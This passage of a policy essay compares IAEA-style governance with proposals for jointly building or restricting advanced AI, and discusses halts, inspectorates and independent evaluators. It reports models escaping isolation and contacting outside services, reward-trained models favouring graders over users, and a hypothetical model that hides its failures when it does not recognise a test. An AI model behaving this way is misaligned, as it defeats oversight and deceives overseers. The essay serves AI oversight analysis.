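Scher and colleagues come closest to copying the IAEA's structure, although their treaty would prevent a project like MAGIC from building anything very advanced. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy, adopt the budget and approve challenge inspections. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would track chips and monitor training. Scher and colleagues write that the council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", but the Board belongs to the IAEA and the council would resemble it only slightly. The Board has 35 members and no vetoes, while the council would act only by consensus and each of its members could veto any decision of the technical body.

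The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would have to submit the code and data beforehand. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. At the IAEA, by contrast, inspectors work for the Agency, not for their governments. The two countries would keep direct control of technical operation because neither trusts the other, or an international staff, to do the checking alone.

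The Director-General would have considerable powers to act without a prior vote. He or she could create and close technical divisions and propose new safeguards. The technical body could order a pause if monitoring during training revealed worrying abilities in a model. In an emergency, the Director-General could immediately change the limits on training, the size at which chip clusters become subject to monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research.

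An emergency change would expire after 30 days unless the council approved it, which keeps an official from making permanent policy. But if the Director-General discovered that models had become dangerous at a tenth of the permitted size and lowered the limit, either government could restore the old limit by withholding its approval for 30 days, even if the other wanted to keep the lower one.

The Director-General would serve four years, renewable once, and the council could recall him or her at any time. The recall power fills a gap in the IAEA's Statute, but the draft doesn't specify grounds for recall, and the consensus rule presumably applies to it. Either Washington or Beijing could then block the dismissal of a Director-General whom the other wanted to remove.

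Scher and colleagues at MIRI reject a joint project for now because nobody, including an international body, knows how to align very advanced AI with human values. Better voting rules would not solve that problem. Someone who thinks present methods are nearly adequate will find this argument much less persuasive and will worry more about which country or company controls the result. Scher and colleagues do list a "globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for lifting the ban, but they leave its governance for later.

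### The proposals compared

| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Build advanced AI as the world's only developer | Build AGI through hired companies | Ban and inspect large training runs |
| Governing body | Not specified | Board of governors | Executive Council, at first the United States and China |
| Voting rule | Not specified | Simple majority by share; two-thirds for major decisions, with six of nine founders in one version | Consensus, with a veto for each member over the technical body |
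| Technical head | Not specified | None; hired companies do the work | Director-General |
| Powers without a vote | Not specified | Not specified | Create divisions; change limits for 30 days in an emergency |
| Removal | Not specified | Not specified for the company or anyone else | Recall by the council |

### Where governments stand

Governments have mostly discussed principles and safety testing for AI that others build. Wasil and colleagues recount that at a 2023 summit in Britain, more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could pose serious dangers and that many of these were best handled through international cooperation. Several governments then set up institutes to test advanced models and formed a network to coordinate the work.

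That cooperation has since weakened. Rost reports that Britain and the United States declined to sign a joint statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, and that the United States withdrew from commitments to test models jointly. Britain's institute depends on companies for access to their models and cannot block a release. It has less formal power over an AI company than the IAEA has over a state with an ordinary safeguards agreement.

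In a proposal his office published on 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. All of these could apply to AI that private companies build, so the Compact is closer to an "IAEA for AI" that inspects than to a joint project that builds AI. Countries could agree to independent checks without deciding who would own an AI, what its alignment target should be or who could dismiss the people running it.

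## Would the IAEA's division of authority work for a jointly built AI?

Governments building an AI together would have to decide which choices to make themselves and which to leave to the engineers. The IAEA has dealt with that problem for nearly seventy years, and there is a good case for copying its division of authority.

Governments would still choose the AI's goals, so a country that helped pay for it would not later discover that a few engineers had decided whose instructions it follows. The engineers could run daily experiments without a vote, just as IAEA inspectors carry out field checks without one. A government that wanted to exaggerate or play down a danger would have to contradict a published technical finding, as American officials did in 2003 after the IAEA found that letters from Niger were forged.

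Technical findings have already had this effect on an AI company. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. The public wording was defensible but flattering, and readers learned this only because outsiders had seen the figures.

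An AI project would differ from an inspectorate in several ways, though, and some of them could undo these advantages.

### Operators would hold the capability itself

An IAEA inspector goes home with measurements, samples and photographs. A corrupt inspector could leak them or falsify a result, but could not make a bomb out of them. Corrupt staff on an AI project could use the AI itself. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that OpenAI had 10,000 AI agents work together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Someone who could start a job of that size without permission could use it to attack a rival government's computer systems.

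The IAEA does hold one valuable material, the reactor uranium in Kazakhstan, and shares custody of it with the host country. A joint AI project could do something similar by requiring two people from different member states to approve any large computing job and splitting the key to the encrypted weights among several governments. These measures should work well against a single dishonest engineer.

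The IAEA's division of authority would work less well against the project's leadership. A thief can copy an AI's weights without removing the original, so nothing goes missing as it does when uranium is stolen. The staff must also use the model every day in their work, and they would probably use it to prepare their reports to the governing body. Rost warns that oversight breaks down when the governed system is part of the process that governs it. Governments would therefore need some advisers who relied on neither the project's staff nor its model.

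### Training would shape the AI's values

Russia objected to the IAEA's state-level concept, a planning method, because it could change how inspectors treated different countries. More fundamentally, an AI's training method can change whose wishes the AI follows. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises Apollo's earlier experiments with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for answers a grader scores highly. As training went on, models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions or what OpenAI's leaders had said they wanted.

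In a joint project, governments might spend a year negotiating an alignment target that treats every member equally. An engineer would then write a grading program to reward answers that fit the target. If the program happened to give higher scores to confident answers than to honest ones, the AI might learn to be confident, which no government would have voted for.

Governments could deal with this by ruling on the AI's behaviour and leaving the training method to engineers. They might approve several hundred worked cases, such as what the AI should do when one member's finance ministry asks for help with sanctions against another member. Engineers could then change the training as they liked, provided the AI still handled those cases in the approved way. Any change in its answers would go back to the governing body. The Secretariat similarly separated new techniques from new demands on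 states in 1995.

Worked cases would reveal most disagreements about values before training began, but they would not detect a model that recognised the approved cases, answered them correctly and behaved differently elsewhere.

### Nobody has agreed on a dangerous amount

IAEA staff can justify frequent visits to a plutonium store by pointing to the significant quantity of 8 kg. AI has no such figure, and Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to pass them.

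Nine companies' policies set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies of xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others. OpenAI has since called for limits that all developers would share, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a limit, but it did not propose a number.

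A defender of the IAEA model can point out that the significant quantity is a convention. For AI, governments could agree to set a similar threshold by the amount of computation in a training run. Belfield noted in 2024 that 10²⁶ operations had become a standard trigger for extra scrutiny, standing in for abilities that developers often discover only after training.

Governments could use a figure like this to decide when the governing body must examine a planned run. But 8 kg of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was fifty years ago, while engineers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computation. Governments would have to revise the figure often, and each revision would restart the argument it was supposed to prevent. The amount of computation also doesn't show whether a model is honest.

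A written argument could replace the count of operations. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in the aviation and nuclear power industries, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. Unlike a count of operations, a safety case can cover honesty, but someone has to judge it, so governments would again have to decide whose judgment to accept.

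### The Board takes weeks

In 1993 the Board took 16 days to turn Blix's request for access to North Korea's hidden sites into a formal demand, which was quick by its standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 paper, puts the time needed to stop a research job's output after a halt order at 35 seconds or less. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that stops the output. If that system breaks down, the models' output also stops.

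Those 35 seconds are how long the machines take to carry out an order, and people take longer to give one. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training used a badly configured address-lookup service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. Most of the delay came after the person began checking, so a faster switch alone would probably have saved little time. Even so, OpenAI acted more than a hundred times faster than the Board did in 1993.

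Standing authority would solve most of this problem, because the project's governing body would not need to vote on each halt, just as the IAEA's Board does not vote on each inspection. But the IAEA has no power to order a halt, so the project's founders would have to write that power themselves and decide who holds it.

### A referral can end in a veto

A joint project would own the computers running its model, so it could deal with a fault in the model by switching them off. For faults of this kind, it would be in a stronger position than the IAEA because it would not need the Security Council or risk a veto there.

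A member government that broke the rules would be harder to punish. If the country hosting the main data centre sent soldiers to seize it, or a member secretly copied the weights, the project could suspend that government's vote and close its accounts. But a government with its own copy of the AI would lose only the later versions. Belfield's idea of withholding advanced chips would hurt most countries and wouldn't require a Security Council vote. It would work much less well against the United States, whose companies design most of those chips.

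Hatz reviews a harsher proposal in which rival powers deter one another by threatening to attack each other's AI infrastructure. In a joint project, the partners would be threatening infrastructure they partly owned. It seems more promising to spread the computers and the keys across several countries before anyone has a reason to cheat, although this would make the project slower and more expensive to run.

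### A hypothetical case: a model that hides its failures

This example and its figures are hypothetical. A joint project is three months into training a new model. Testers give the model 1,000 programming tasks. It fails 200 of them but reports success on 30 of those failures. The testers then give it a similar set of tasks disguised as ordinary work. It fails 200 again but reports success on 70 of them.

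This suggests that the model is more honest when it recognises a test. Alternatively, the disguised tasks may have been harder to check, or the software recording the results may have been faulty. The testers read the model's written reasoning and find no sign that it intended to deceive. That is only mildly reassuring, because a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledged in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

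If a jointly built AI project copied the IAEA's reporting chain, testers would report a concern to their managers, who would ask the engineers to explain. If the explanation was weak, the technical head would report to the governing body, which could demand action, find a breach and refer the case to an outside council. Training would continue in the meantime, because only the governing body could order a response. The IAEA's two longest disputes suggest how long this could take.

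| Step | North Korea, 1992–93 | Iran, 2019–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff find a discrepancy and seek an explanation | About 7 months | About 6 years |
| From the Director General's formal request or report to the Board's decision | 16 days | 12 days |
| From that decision to referral | 35 days | 454 days |
| From referral to the Security Council's resolution (North Korea) or first discussion (Iran) | 40 days | 48 days |
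| Total after the request or report | 91 days | 514 days |

If a case followed North Korea's timeline, the outside council would respond about ten months after the first test. Belfield notes that the most capable systems take months to train, so the training run might be over and the model in use by then. If it followed Iran's timeline, the council would first discuss the case nearly 17 months after the technical head reported it.

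This comparison is too harsh on the IAEA, because much of the delay came from states that kept inspectors out or from governments that were still negotiating with those states. A joint AI project could open its own laboratory to inspectors at once. The fairest figure to use is the 12 to 16 days that the Board took after a formal request or report, but that is a long time to leave a suspect model running. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped isolation during a test of its hacking abilities and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

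In a revised chain, the officer on duty would stop the run first. With a system like OpenAI's, the model would stop producing output within 35 seconds of the order. The technical head would have 24 hours to inform the governing body and a separate inspectorate in writing. The inspectorate would then repeat the tests with tasks the engineers had never seen. The halt would end after seven days unless the inspectorate confirmed a problem. If it confirmed one, the governing body would meet by day 14 and could restart the run by simple majority.

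If the inspectorate finds on day five that the recording software was faulty, training resumes and the project has lost less than a week. If the original finding holds up, engineers have to retrain the model, and they may accidentally teach it to hide its failures better. Only results from the inspectorate's unseen tasks would show whether the retraining had worked.

Three months later, the false reports have fallen from 35 per cent of failures to 2 per cent, and a rival company has released a better model. Several governments now want to release theirs. No engineer can tell them whether 2 per cent is acceptable. If they had agreed on a limit of 1 per cent before training began, they would have chosen it without knowing who would be ahead.

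### What the changes would cost

If the technical head could halt the AI without a vote, some halts would be false alarms. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 while it investigated the escape to the chatbot, and it has said that the pause hurt it competitively. A halt could also do harm if hospitals or armed forces depended on the model, and a technical head might use one to put pressure on governments in a dispute about money. The head should therefore have more power to halt training than to halt a service people already use, where the power might cover only the faulty function.

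The review after seven days matters in case governments cannot agree. If every halt lapsed without their approval, a deadlock would allow a suspect model to restart, and if every halt continued until they voted to lift it, one official could stop the project indefinitely. Requiring the inspectorate to confirm the halt means that two independent bodies must believe there is a danger before a halt can last, but it also gives the inspectorate a great deal of power.

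The IAEA's uranium bank has criteria fixed in advance, but they are untested because the bank has never had a customer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is closer to what an AI project would need. Under its April 2025 version, OpenAI would not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until safeguards had "sufficiently" reduced the risk. A group of experts advised on whether safeguards met that standard, the company's leaders could reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversaw the leaders' decisions. A joint project could give the leaders' role to governments, but someone would still have to judge whether the risk had been "sufficiently" reduced.

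Such criteria also age quickly. By August 2026, 16 months after publishing the April 2025 version of its safety rules, OpenAI had admitted that they were out of date and was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). A joint project could set its criteria to expire, perhaps after six months, and bar any release until governments had renewed them. But a group of governments large enough to block renewal could then freeze every release, including safe ones. For minor updates, the project could adapt the US medical device regulator's procedure, described by Rost, for products that keep changing after approval.

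The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council object. The same default would be reckless for releasing an AI, because in a governing body of nine states with one vote each, a model would be released unless seven voted to stop it. The default makes more sense for investigations, since an unnecessary one usually does no worse than waste time. Seven states would have to vote to shut down the inquiry into the hidden failures, so any three could keep it going.

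Those three could also prolong a groundless inquiry to delay a model they disliked. Conversely, governments might never ask for an inquiry, as happened with challenge inspections. If every confirmed halt automatically opened an inquiry, no government would have to accuse another.

A reporting deadline would fill a gap in the IAEA's rules, which let the Director General decide when an unanswered question has become a breach. But reports would be hasty and sometimes wrong, and staff might avoid writing things down or decide that an alarm did not count. The 24 hours should therefore start at the halt, which leaves a record, rather than when somebody judges a problem serious. Minor alerts that caused no halt could go into a monthly summary so that governors don't stop reading them.

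Staff should also have a way around a reluctant technical head. Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and when people disagree, its safety advisory group decides. In a joint project, the inspectorate could make that decision.

With a single non-renewable term, the technical head would not need governments' votes for reappointment, as ElBaradei did in 2005. Governments would also lose one of their few ways to reward good work, or to correct bad work short of dismissal. Six years might be long enough to learn the job, but AI changes so fast that a head whose expertise was current at the start could be badly out of date by the end.

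A single term also wouldn't stop the head from wanting other jobs. Grossi ran for UN Secretary-General while reporting on governments that could veto him, and the head of an AI project could also expect lucrative offers from companies. The project would need a waiting period before the head could work for a member government or an AI developer. That would put off some good candidates, particularly those who could earn far more elsewhere.

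### Who would inspect the project?

The IAEA's Director General runs the Agency's own operations and also oversees the inspectors who check them. An AI project could avoid this weakness with a separate inspectorate. The closest existing equivalents are the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI let into their offices in late 2026.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions, but that publishing some of the evidence would help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their reasoning and conclusions.

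| | Anthropic, earlier terms | Anthropic, October–November 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR | METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Internal risk report only | Close to an employee's, for six people | An agreed scope for each organisation |
| Power over publication | Veto | No veto | Can request delays |
| Power to redact | Any part | Any non-public information | Confidential information |
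| What evaluators can disclose about the limits | METR published the terms | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes Anthropic's earlier terms. The company could have vetoed that review, but it redacted nothing. In October, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic had since given up the veto. The company kept the power to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

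According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The first review, under stricter terms, had led to no redactions, probably because the evaluators had seen much less. The second review gave readers better-informed conclusions, but they could check less of the reasoning behind them.

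OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lets its four evaluators publish independently, subject to redactions and requests for delay, and sets rules for conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. OpenAI gives its evaluators narrower access than Anthropic does. Apollo was to have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not keep that promise. Researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

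By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were openly disputing the scope. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that other researchers thought the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding. A company that controls the scope has less need to redact, because evaluators cannot publish what they never saw. Because Apollo had the right to describe the limits on its assessment, the public at least learned of the dispute.

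SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR's reports that autumn count against the article's blunt "No", since METR did contradict the company in public. But Gyges is right about the revocable authority. A joint project could do better if its founding treaty gave the inspectorate its own budget and the right to choose what to examine, and let only a large majority of governments dismiss its head.

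The inspectorate would compete with the project for a small number of experts, and every extra person with access to the weights would increase the risk of a leak. Repeating tests and monitoring the model would also use computing power. The Next Web reports that OpenAI put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at 20 per cent.

The project would also need a rule on redaction, which neither company's terms provide. When the Board met in closed session over North Korea in 1993, its member governments saw evidence that the public did not. An AI inspectorate could likewise remove dangerous details from its public reports but give the governing body the full text. Some of those details would help a member build a rival AI, so governments might let only a small committee read them. The other members would then have to vote on a halt or a release without seeing all the evidence.
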